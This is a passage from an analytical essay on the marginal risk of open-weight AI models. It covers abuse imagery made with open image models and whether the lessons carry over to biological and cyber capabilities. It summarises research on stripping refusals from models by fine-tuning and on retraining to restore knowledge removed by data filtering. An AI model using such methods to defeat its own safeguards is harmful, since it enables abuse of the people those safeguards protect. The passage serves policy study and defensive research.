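The ruling nonetheless matters most for open models, because no company sees what a person makes at home with downloaded weights. Federal prosecutors in those three states can no longer charge someone merely for possessing an image of an invented child that never leaves his home. State prosecutors may still be able to, because the ruling does not bind state courts. In the UK, possessing such an image is a crime.

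## How much harm the open releases added: marginal-risk analysis

Premise 3 is that open releases caused abuse that would not otherwise have happened. Counts of abusive images measure total abuse, not how much the releases added. People made fake nudes long before Stable Diffusion, and Grok, a closed service, produced millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. The size of the added harm therefore depends on what the open releases are compared with.

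### A method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extra risk society faces because of open models, compared with closed models, older technology or some other reference point. They borrowed their method from computer security, where analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect. An analysis of any kind of misuse should take six steps:

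1. Identify the threat, meaning who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence that open models add risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then scored one published study for each of seven misuses. On the fourth step, they found no evidence of added risk in the studies of phishing emails, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. They found some evidence in the studies of voice-cloning scams and NCII, and clear evidence only in the study of CSAM, which was also the only one to complete all six steps.

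The scores measure how thorough each study was, not how dangerous each risk is. A thorough study could conclude that the added risk is tiny, and Kapoor and colleagues say that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

They reached their own conclusions in a separate analysis of two misuses. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low for the models of early 2024. For NCII they found "considerable marginal risk". Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. They had no obvious motive to exaggerate this harm, which makes their finding somewhat more credible.

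### What people could do before 2022

The threat is easy to identify. Kapoor and colleagues describe individuals and online groups who make sexual images of public figures and of people they know. Most of these people need no technical training. Offenders who want CSAM are a separate group, some of whom are willing to learn technical skills.

All of these people had tools before Stable Diffusion. Skilled users of photo editors could put one person's face on another's body, and face-swapping programs spread from 2017. One undressing app had more than 95,000 users in 2019. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a 2020 report on a Telegram bot used to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Undressing tools need only a photograph, so by then making a crude fake nude took almost no skill.

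General-purpose image generators were much less useful to abusers at that time. According to Kamachee and colleagues, these generators were unstable, often produced obvious fakes, and took expertise to run. OpenAI's first DALL-E made only low-resolution pictures and was closed to the public.

| | Before 2022 | With open image models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Considerable for a convincing edit, little for an undressing tool | Little, once someone has shared a variant or built a service |
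| Time | A lot for each convincing picture | Minutes, for as many pictures as the user wants |
| Realism | Inconsistent | Often good enough to pass for a photograph |
| Choice of target | Anyone, but mostly by altering an existing picture | Anyone with a few photographs, in any scene |
| Cost of altering a generator | Thousands of dollars or more | A home computer |

The last row comes from David Thiel, who described the fall in cost in *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, an episode of Stanford's Moderated Content podcast recorded in early 2024. Cheaper alteration matters because a hobbyist can do work that used to need a laboratory's budget, and then share the result.

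The open models seem to have reduced the skill needed by less than people often claim, because undressing tools had already removed most of that barrier. They made a bigger difference to realism and the range of scenes. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes their arrival as a "significant step-change" after the earlier face-swapping tools.

Few figures are available from both before and after 2022. The undressing app had 95,000 users in 2019, while 34 services had 24 million visitors in September 2023, about 250 times as many. But the first figure covers a single app, and many visitors never make a picture. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by ActiveFence, a company that tracks online abuse, that discussion threads about making AI images of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Both comparisons suggest a large increase after the open releases,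 but they can't show how much of it the releases caused.

### A baseline measured too late

The study that Kapoor and colleagues scored as complete is *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn. It predicted that sexual images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common, and found that offenders were using the same open models and techniques to make CSAM.

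As a baseline for the risk without open models, Kapoor and colleagues use the study's finding that less than 1% of the CSAM files on the forums it sampled were photorealistic computer-generated images. But Thorn dates that figure to June 2023, ten months after the release of Stable Diffusion, so it can't serve as a baseline. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) provides a rougher but more suitable one. According to this US government report, most synthetic CSAM was unrealistic, such as anime-style drawings, before AI systems became widely available.

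The 1% figure is also some evidence against the view that the added harm is enormous. When Thorn repeated the analysis, the share was still about 1%, though the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%. The Internet Watch Foundation's share for 2025 was also about 1%. In these samples, AI images have not displaced the older material.

A small share of all files may still be a large share of the new ones. Alex Stamos, who co-hosts the podcast, said the system for catching offenders is built on the assumption that 99% of the material in circulation is old. If that were right, and AI images made up 1% of the files, they would account for all the new material. Stamos was speaking loosely, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why researchers should compare AI images with newly made CSAM rather than with everything offenders have shared for decades.

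### Defences designed for old images

That assumption also matters for the third step. Online companies find most CSAM by comparing uploads with lists of known images, which don't include newly generated pictures. Thiel said that companies could no longer rely on this matching because people were producing thousands of new images every day. Open models have therefore added to the number of images and made an existing defence less effective.

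Defences against NCII have a similar weakness. The nonprofit Stop NCII coordinates the removal of known intimate images across several platforms, but someone first has to identify each new fake, and one abuser with a generator can make images faster than a victim can report them.

In early 2024, police and child-safety groups told Thiel that they could still recognise most generated images, though the share they missed was growing. Ordinary viewers were easier to fool, and the harm to a victim of NCII depends largely on whether classmates or colleagues believe the picture.

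### Four possible comparisons

Open models clearly added harm compared with the tools of 2021. They let offenders make new, realistic images of a known abuse victim in any scene, and they let people with no editing skill make similar images of an acquaintance. Photo editors and face-swapping programs were only partial substitutes.

The difference in harm between open models and closed services is smaller. NTIA notes that the fake nudes of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, one of the most publicised cases, came from a closed model. If nobody had published weights, some of the people who now use undressing services would have found a closed service that let them do much the same, but only while its owner allowed it. Committed offenders would have lost more, because they need the weights to use a model privately without records and to make adapters they can trade.

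If Stability AI had kept its weights private, another developer might have published a similar model a few months later. In that case, Stability AI's decision to release added only a few months of harm. This is a reasonable defence of a single company, but it does not weaken premise 3, which is about open releases as a group.

The most useful comparison for future developers is with an open release whose training data excluded sexual content from the start. Laboratory tests suggest that determined users would have retrained such a model, and they would have shared the result. There might have been fewer variants, and those might have been worse at generating sexual content. We can't tell from Stable Diffusion 2, because its users could go back to version 1.

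Premise 3 therefore holds for the kind of harm, because open models made possible some abuse that neither older software nor a well-run closed service allowed. The amount of added harm is much less certain. It is probably large for realistic CSAM made at home and for images of private people in invented scenes. It is smaller for simple fake nudes, which people could already make in 2019.

### How hard the added risk is to defend against

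Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, many of which can run on a phone or laptop, but they considered a crackdown on variants built for NCII both feasible and warranted.

That now looks optimistic, because volunteers have since moved thousands of the models that Civitai banned to another site, and newer tools can make a fake of someone without a model variant for that person.

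Kapoor and colleagues also explicitly assumed that people would keep misusing the released models even if later ones had robust safeguards, and that abuse would move to small or encrypted platforms when large ones acted against it. Both assumptions have held up well.

### The US government's review

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on the risks and benefits of widely available model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, received 332 public comments while preparing it.

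In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, including by restricting access to models. Prem Trivedi, policy director of the Open Technology Institute, welcomed the agency's broad approach in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024).

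NTIA wrote that the volume and speed of abuse imagery production meant open models presented "an increase in marginal risk" over both closed models and existing technologies. It also warned that the amount of material could overwhelm platforms' safety teams and the police. By contrast, it called the added risk from weapons and cyberattacks unclear.

That finding fits poorly with the agency's own definition of marginal risk. Under that definition, the risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technologies, *including smaller AI models*, and must come from future releases, beyond the risk from models already public. NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as outside its remit. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million, and no open text-to-image model at the time exceeded 10 billion. Under a strict reading of the definition, the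 harm from Stable Diffusion is part of the baseline, not a marginal risk.

The agency acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models below its size limit. A rule that applied only above that limit would have missed the base model that Thorn found was most popular with dedicated child abusers.

The third condition causes a more general problem. Suppose three open models can each support the same amount of abuse. If one had never been released, people would have used the other two, so each model, judged separately, adds no harm. Yet if none of the three had been released, the abuse would not have happened. A regulator who assesses releases one at a time could therefore approve all three and allow all of the harm. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it wrote that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. Regulators could reduce the problem by also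 assessing how much harm a whole generation of models adds.

President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Later laws on abuse imagery contain no general ban on publishing weights, so they are closer to NTIA's finding on abuse imagery than to a general policy on open models.

### What open image models are good for

Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method measures only risk. It cannot be used to judge whether a release was worthwhile, because it doesn't weigh the benefits or the drawbacks of keeping a model closed.

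Open releases also have real benefits. According to NTIA, they let artists and small businesses use advanced tools without paying for a closed service. People can edit confidential pictures without sending them to another company. Researchers can test a model for bias and repeat an experiment years later, which is impossible once the owner of a closed model retires it. Users also have some control over what a model may draw. Many adults want to make erotic art of people who do not exist, which is lawful in many places, but strict closed services don't allow it.

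Openness has helped child protection too. The tests that flag abusive adapters without generating a picture need the base model's weights, though sites need these tests only because people can make and share adapters. Most of what researchers know about the weakness of image safeguards comes from experiments on open models. The Stanford team could find abuse material in Stable Diffusion's training data only because the data was open, and Kapoor and colleagues note that open weights alone do not allow this kind of check.

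Kapoor and colleagues write that the economic gains from open models are largely undocumented, so the benefits, like the harms, have no reliable total.

Most of these benefits would survive if developers removed sexual content from the training data. Landscape artists and firms that make product pictures would lose little. People who draw human figures would lose more, as users of Stable Diffusion 2 complained, and people who make lawful erotic art would lose the most. The practical choice for image models is therefore often between an open release trained on filtered data and one trained on unfiltered data, and the general case for openness is not a reason to prefer either.

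### Whether the blame lies further down the chain

Defenders of open releases often blame the people who modify models for abuse and the sites that host the results. They have a strong case. Hobbyists trained the variants most popular with offenders, and sites left many abusive files online for months. Kapoor and colleagues add that open developers would find it difficult or impossible to follow rules making them responsible for all later use, since they cannot see or stop what users do.

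Still, the base model contributes some of the ability to produce CSAM. Stamos described creators of adult-content variants who had not set out to make CSAM but warned users that the variants could produce images of children by accident. The model could combine sexual content with children partly because its original developers had trained it on both.

Blame is also separate from marginal risk. If a burglar uses a ladder that a builder left outside, the burglar is guilty, but the burglary might not have happened without the ladder. A developer estimating how much harm a release will add has to count foreseeable abuse by other people, even though those people are to blame for it.

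Courts may have to decide how far legal responsibility extends. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a company's chief executive, or a researcher who has published a model, is arrested for facilitating CSAM. It concedes that this may sound far-fetched. Kapoor and colleagues propose, more modestly, that developers say which safeguards they have applied and which they leave to the companies that build on their models.

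### Data that would measure the difference

Neither Kapoor and colleagues nor NTIA estimates how many abusive images would exist if nobody had released an open image model. NTIA says precise figures are hard to produce because the models are fairly new and such harms are hard to report accurately. By Kapoor and colleagues' summary, even the CSAM study they scored as complete relies on the share of images made with Stable Diffusion and a list of the harms they cause. That share does not measure what the same offenders would have done with other tools.

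Investigators could use seized computers to record whether each convicted offender had made fakes before August 2022, which program he used then, and which he used later. The case for a large added harm would be stronger if most had made no fakes before the open releases, and weaker if most had switched from a face-swapping program. Police catch an unrepresentative group, so these records would be better evidence about committed offenders than about teenagers with an app.

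Victim helpline records could provide a second test. Many helplines have probably received reports of both fakes and real intimate photographs shared without consent. Both kinds of report rise when more people hear about a helpline, but open image models should mainly affect reports of fakes. A researcher could compare the two monthly series from 2019 onwards and look for a change in fakes relative to real photographs after August 2022, and again after the open video models of 2025. Improvements in closed services would make the result harder to interpret, so the researcher would also need to identify the models used to make at least a sample of the fakes.

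Undressing services hold the most direct evidence. Their payment records would show when customers arrived, and their servers would show which model the operator ran. Police or a court could obtain both when shutting down a service and check whether business grew after the operator switched to an open model.

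## Which features carry over to biological and cyber capabilities

Premise 5 is a forecast that what happened with image models will happen with models that have more dangerous abilities. There is already good evidence for its first claim, that people will remove the safeguards from those models too. Its second claim, that serious harm will follow, depends on matters that have little to do with safeguards, such as whether a model's output does damage by itself and how many people want to misuse the model.

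Biological and cyber misuse differ from image abuse in different ways, so the table treats them separately.

| Feature | Abuse images | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the output itself the harm? | Yes | No, it takes materials, skill and many further steps | Partly: code can do damage, but only to a vulnerable target |
| Can the user see at once that it worked? | Yes | No | Often, by running the code |
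| How many people are motivated? | Very many | Very few | Many, often for money |
| Is data to restore a removed ability easy to get? | Yes | Hard for expert text, easier for protein data | Probably |
| Does the model run on home hardware? | Yes | Small specialised models can; the most capable general ones cannot | The most capable ones cannot |
| What alternatives exist? | Photo editors, face-swapping, careless closed services | The internet, textbooks, trained people | Existing hacking tools, closed models |
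| What can defenders do? | Remove images and tools afterwards | Screen orders for DNA, strengthen public health | Fix software flaws |
| How much harm does one event do? | Grave harm, usually to one person | Up to millions of deaths | Anything from nuisance to serious disruption |

### Safeguards on open language models

Most of the concern about biology and cyber is about language models, and people already remove the safeguards from many open-weight ones. In the November 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to have no safeguards. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

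Some of these models are in use. Reuters reported in January 2026, in a story carried by Newsmax, that the security companies SentinelOne and Censys had spent 293 days examining computers that ran open language models and were accessible to anyone over the internet. Someone had removed the guardrails on hundreds of them. The researchers could read the operator's standing instructions to the model in about a quarter of cases. They judged that 7.5% of those, or about 2% of all the models they observed, could enable harm. They could not tell what most of the other models were for. The story gives no example of a large attack that depended on one of these models.

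So premises 1 and 2 seem to hold for language models as well, at least when the safeguard is training the model to refuse. But removing the refusals only lets the model share what it already knows, so that knowledge limits how dangerous this makes it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed services have the same weakness, because some let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. It cites researchers who defeated the safety training of a closed OpenAI model this way for less than $0.20, and concludes that restricting open releases leaves the more fundamental problem untouched. The technique does work on closed models, but the owner of a closed service can inspect the training examples a customer uploads, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning. A developer can do none of these things once people have downloaded the weights.

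### From a model's answer to a biological weapon

An image model produces the finished abusive image, but a person given text about biology by a language model would still have to obtain materials, carry out difficult laboratory work and notice when something had gone wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help with that work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, five tasks that together simulate the process of making a virus. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

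Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

The models may still have helped. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked. On one task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

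The trial is also the best evidence on whether users can tell if a model's output is right. On the task where participants most needed exact technical answers, the models often gave wrong ones, and Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Users of an image model can see at a glance that a picture is wrong and ask for another, so they are hardly hindered even when most attempts fail. In a laboratory, a wrong answer can waste days of work before anyone notices it.

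The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process. In other ways, the trial may understate the danger. It used models from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since. The participants were beginners, while someone with biological training could check a model's suggestions and might gain more from them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

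The image case differs from biology most in how far the models took unskilled users. Stable Diffusion, with a shared variant, let people with no skill produce finished images. In biology, the models of 2025 helped beginners get somewhat further through the work, but very few completed it.

### Restoring what a filter removed

Creţu and colleagues undid the effect of data filtering on an image model with only minutes of training. In the equivalent experiment on a language model, the filtering was much harder to undo.

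In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some of the models, they first removed training documents about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The stricter filter removed all documents flagged by a list of terms, 8 to 9% of the total. The milder filter used a small classifier to restore flagged documents that looked harmless. The researchers then tested the models on public questions that experts had written as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

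The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general subjects, and on one version of the biology test they did no better than chance. They then withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biological text (a token is a word or part of one), more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless further training, such as a company might do with its own documents, did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

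A filtered model still answered well when the researchers gave it a passage containing the answer. Adding a further safeguard after training helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can find the right document has less need of the model. That is partly true, but a model can also explain a document that its reader would not otherwise understand.

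A training run of ten thousand steps is also cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do 100 steps could do thousands more for very little money, but they think the real obstacle is getting the text to train on. They used an existing research collection that, with its test questions, had cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

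If this is right, the protection depends on how scarce the missing data is, which explains much of the difference from images. Someone who wants to teach an image model about nudity needs only a few hundred pictures, and they are easy to find. Expert text about a narrow field of biology is scarcer, and only an expert can tell good text from bad.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested a case where the data is not scarce. They studied protein language models, which learn from protein sequences as a chatbot learns from sentences. Scientists use these models to design medicines and usually publish the weights. Some developers already leave virus data out of training as a precaution. The researchers trained models of several sizes with and without that data. Filtering it out made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but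 barely changed their other abilities, and the effect was larger in bigger models.

Further training on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability. Retraining even the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, which is mildly encouraging for larger models, but any research group and many private individuals could afford to retrain models this small. Protein models therefore resemble image models more than they resemble the language models in *Deep Ignorance* in how cheaply the lost ability can be restored. The similarity ends there, because turning a better prediction about a protein into a weapon would still take much more work.

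Filtering could become stronger if combined with a second measure during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text, then at regular intervals used some of them to make the model worse at predicting such text. Medicine was a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. They then measured how much medical text it would take to retrain each model to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

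| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The trend matters more than any single row, since the advantage grew with every increase in model size and the damage to general ability stayed small. But the trend may not continue, because the largest model here is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues used and tiny compared with a commercial one. The 2.09 million tokens are about as much text as fifteen or twenty books, and about 0.01% of the model's original training data.

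Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in this experiment but resisted 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi measured when a model could predict medical text as well as before, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer specialised questions. A model may pick up a subject's vocabulary and style long before it knows the facts, which is a good reason not to compare tamper-resistance figures from different papers.

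Teams that filtered toxic language out of training data found that it gave little lasting protection and sometimes made models easier to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works better on *knowledge*, which is precise and comes from a small number of documents, than on *propensities*, such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything, which a model can show without knowing any particular fact. Abuse imagery fits neither category well. A model has to learn to draw a naked body, but the Pokémon experiment by Creţu and colleagues suggests that a model picks up a new visual subject from very few examples.

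Even if the data is scarce, one person's retrained model could still be used by everyone who downloads it, as happened with images. The difficulty of assembling expert text protects the public only until someone who has done it publishes the text or the retrained model. Far fewer people would want to do that for weapons than for pornography, and sharing sites would have a much stronger reason to remove the result, but a single release would be enough to end that protection.

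None of these experiments covers cyber capabilities. Filtering looks harder there, because attackers need the same knowledge that programmers use to find and fix their own mistakes. A model trained without it would probably be worse at programming, and few developers would accept that.

### The delay before open models catch up in cyber

Cyber capabilities are closer to the image case than biological ones in some ways. Working code can do damage without a laboratory, and an attacker who runs it usually finds out quickly whether it worked. Models can also carry out parts of an attack themselves, which reduces the need for a skilled person.

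In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from what a technically minded beginner could do to expert level. The second was a simulated company network, where the model had to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

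The best open model was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. On the short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated network it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out seven months before GLM-5.2. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models, so the gap appears to be narrowing. AISI also reports that the open models' safeguards hardly hindered its testers.

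These figures come from tests on simulated networks that had no human defenders or alarms, and GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through the chain. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underestimated them slightly. It warns against using the results to predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models made in April 2026, or to draw conclusions about other capabilities, which would include biology.

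Home hardware matters less for cyber than it did for images. The most capable open language models need professional machines, but an attacker can rent them cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, compared with $85 for the closed models. An attacker may not even need to rent, since SentinelOne and Censys researchers warned that criminals could take over other people's computers that already run open models. Running models at home mattered for CSAM mostly because offenders wanted privacy. Renting a machine leaves some traces, such as payment details, but the machine's owner does not normally read what a customer's model writes.

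During a lag of four to seven months, a company that can use the best closed models has time to look for flaws in its software and fix them before attackers have an open model of similar ability. AISI calls this preparation time, but it is short for a hospital or a town council that takes a year to replace an old system.

The image case had almost the same delay, since Stable Diffusion came out four months after DALL-E 2. But those months did not help the people whom the open model later harmed, because a woman cannot alter her photographs to stop others from making nude versions of them.

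Openness also helps defenders in cyber, a benefit with little equivalent for abuse images. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a July 2026 letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that the guardrails of closed models hindered people responding to that month's attack on Hugging Face, and that an open-weight model helped them instead. One incident cannot show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the letter is campaigning for open models. But it does point to a real drawback of strict safeguards, since a request to analyse an attack can look very much like a request to carry one out.

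Defenders against biological misuse have a different advantage, because anyone who wants to turn a model's answer into a weapon has to obtain physical materials, and a supplier can refuse to sell them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a study that measured what AI systems can do in biology, recommends stronger screening by companies that make DNA to order, removing dangerous data before training, and checking the identity of researchers who want access to the most sensitive abilities. Screening works whether the buyer used an open or a closed model. Image abuse requires only a photograph, so there is no supplier who could refuse.

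Tse and colleagues estimate the danger of an open release by considering the setting in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the result. Because of the last factor, releasing the same model could be acceptable in a country where every DNA supplier checks its orders and reckless in one where none do.

### Many frequent harms and a few catastrophic ones

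Evidence on abuse imagery is plentiful mainly because so many people are involved. The invented numbers below illustrate why that evidence is of little use for judging rare and very severe misuse.

Suppose 100,000 people each try once a year to make an abusive image, and their success rate rises from 5% before an open release to 50% after it. Suppose also that 100 people each try once a year to cause a catastrophe, and their chance of success rises from 0.1% before the release to 0.2% after it.

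| | People trying | Success rate | Expected successes a year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 100,000 | 5%, rising to 50% | 5,000, rising to 50,000 | 45,000 |
| Catastrophe | 100 | 0.1%, rising to 0.2% | 0.1, rising to 0.2 | 0.1 |

The image release raises the success rate tenfold, while the second release only doubles it, and it leads to 450,000 times as many extra successes. The second release still does more harm if one catastrophe is more than 450,000 times as bad as one abusive image. For example, if one catastrophe kills a million people, the second release adds 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths a year. Most people would consider that worse than 45,000 abusive images, terrible as those are.

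The two cases also differ in what an observer would see. Within weeks, the flood of images would be obvious to everyone. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% before the release, and 1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18% after it

so in most years nothing would happen in either case. Five years would pass without a catastrophe 61% of the time if the release had made no difference, and 37% of the time if it had doubled the risk. Five quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that the release was safe.

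An experiment would not settle the matter either. A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which had groups of 77 and 76 people, would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

None of this shows that an open release would double the risk of a catastrophe. If only ten people were trying, the expected deaths would fall to 10,000, and if the model didn't help them, the release would add none. The same arithmetic can make almost any release look unacceptable, because if the imagined disaster is large enough, even a tiny added probability produces many expected deaths. The calculation depends on how many people want to cause mass death, how often they would fail, and how much a model would help, and the image case provides no information about any of these.

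In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates the harm from open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He guesses that such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-protected closed models had that ability. Most of these expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people.

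Greenblatt stresses that he is very uncertain, and his figures are only roughly consistent. He puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000, so a total of 100,000 requires a chance of about 0.3%, or a pandemic worse than COVID-19. One reader objected that terrorists who want to do the most damage already have easier methods and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that such people are rare, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for the low probabilities he has in mind.

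He also guesses that filtering out the relevant data might reduce the risk two- or threefold, and thinks much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of it. The screening would become less effective once models could help with original weapons research.

### How far people generalise from the image case

People who know this evidence well disagree about what the image case means for other releases, and some treat it as a warning about all of them. In his talk, Casper describes sexual deepfakes, including those of children, as one of the first areas where AI has had widespread and devastating effects, and uses them to argue that anyone who takes AI safety seriously must take open-weight models seriously. A forum post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, goes further. It argues that open models would probably undermine most or all of the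 defences that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has proposed against dangerous AI, partly because people can easily remove the models' guardrails.

The warning is well founded about safeguards, since many developers of language models rely on refusals, which people remove about as easily as they removed the first image filters. It is weaker as a prediction of harm, because the image models had huge numbers of willing users and their output needed no further work. Casper is also an author of several of the most important papers on both sides of the comparison, including Kamachee and colleagues' study of image models and *Deep Ignorance*, so the agreement between these papers is less independent than it looks.

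*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that because people can alter a model after its release, developers should test what it can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm. OpenAI did so before it released gpt-oss in 2025. It trained the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Transformer objects that each release raises the level of danger against which the next model is compared, so a company using this standard could approve a series of small increases that add up to a large one. The same problem affects marginal-risk comparisons of image models.

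Others regard abuse imagery as a special case. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author of the marginal-risk framework, told Tech Brew (2024) that CSAM and NCII "stand alone for the most part" among the misuses with growing evidence of harm. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI reportedly made the stronger claim in June 2026 that CSAM was the only example she knew of in which closed models were clearly safer. Biderman does not ignore the dangers of open models, since she had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*.

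Bommasani was right about the evidence in 2024, and the features in the table explain why. Abuse images are frequent and visible, and each one is harmful in itself, so evidence accumulates quickly. A small added chance of a catastrophe would produce no evidence until the catastrophe happened. The absence of documented biological harm therefore supports the special-case view much less than it appears to. Cyberattacks are a better test because they are common enough to count. If open models were adding a great deal of harm there, investigators should start to find that they were used in successful attacks.

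Biderman's comparison also depends on the closed service chosen. As Grok showed, closed models are clearly safer than open ones with respect to CSAM only if their owners run them responsibly.

Greenblatt fits neither group. He expects open models to cause far more deaths than anyone attributes to image models, yet he advises people mainly worried about losing control of AI not to campaign against releasing open models at the capability level he considers. He argues that outside researchers need open weights to study how to make AI safe, and he thinks the danger they could help prevent is much larger than the harm from release. He also rejects opposing early releases merely to set a precedent for later, more dangerous ones. A reader replied that safety researchers mostly use small open models, so a company could withhold its largest model without hindering that research much. Greenblatt answered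 that he expects larger models to become more useful to researchers, and agreed that the matter is quite uncertain.

A narrower lesson is that developers should act before they release the weights, mainly by controlling what the model learns. Casper also argues for this, and Glarou and Jaggi say that developers should build suppression into the design of a base model instead of adding it afterwards. Some image-model companies have adopted similar language. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), Black Forest Labs claims that its newest models, FLUX.2, had more than ten times fewer vulnerabilities in tests by outsiders. That is a company's account of its own product, and tests of a model as released don't reliably predict what people will do with it after retraining.

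The image case is rather weak support for the narrower lesson, because users of Stable Diffusion 2 could go back to version 1 and the filter tested in the laboratory failed quickly. *Deep Ignorance* is stronger support, because its filter withstood a serious attempt to undo it, though only for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. The protein experiments show that filtering holds up less well when the missing data is easy to get. Someone deciding whether to rely on filtering should therefore ask how hard it would be for an attacker to find the removed material.

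*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release each model by assessing its risks, instead of choosing between open and closed. They would combine openness with investment in society's ability to cope with misuse. A small image model trained on filtered data, a language model without dangerous biological knowledge and a highly capable cyber model could then have different rules. Somebody would still have to decide where to draw the boundaries, and Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.
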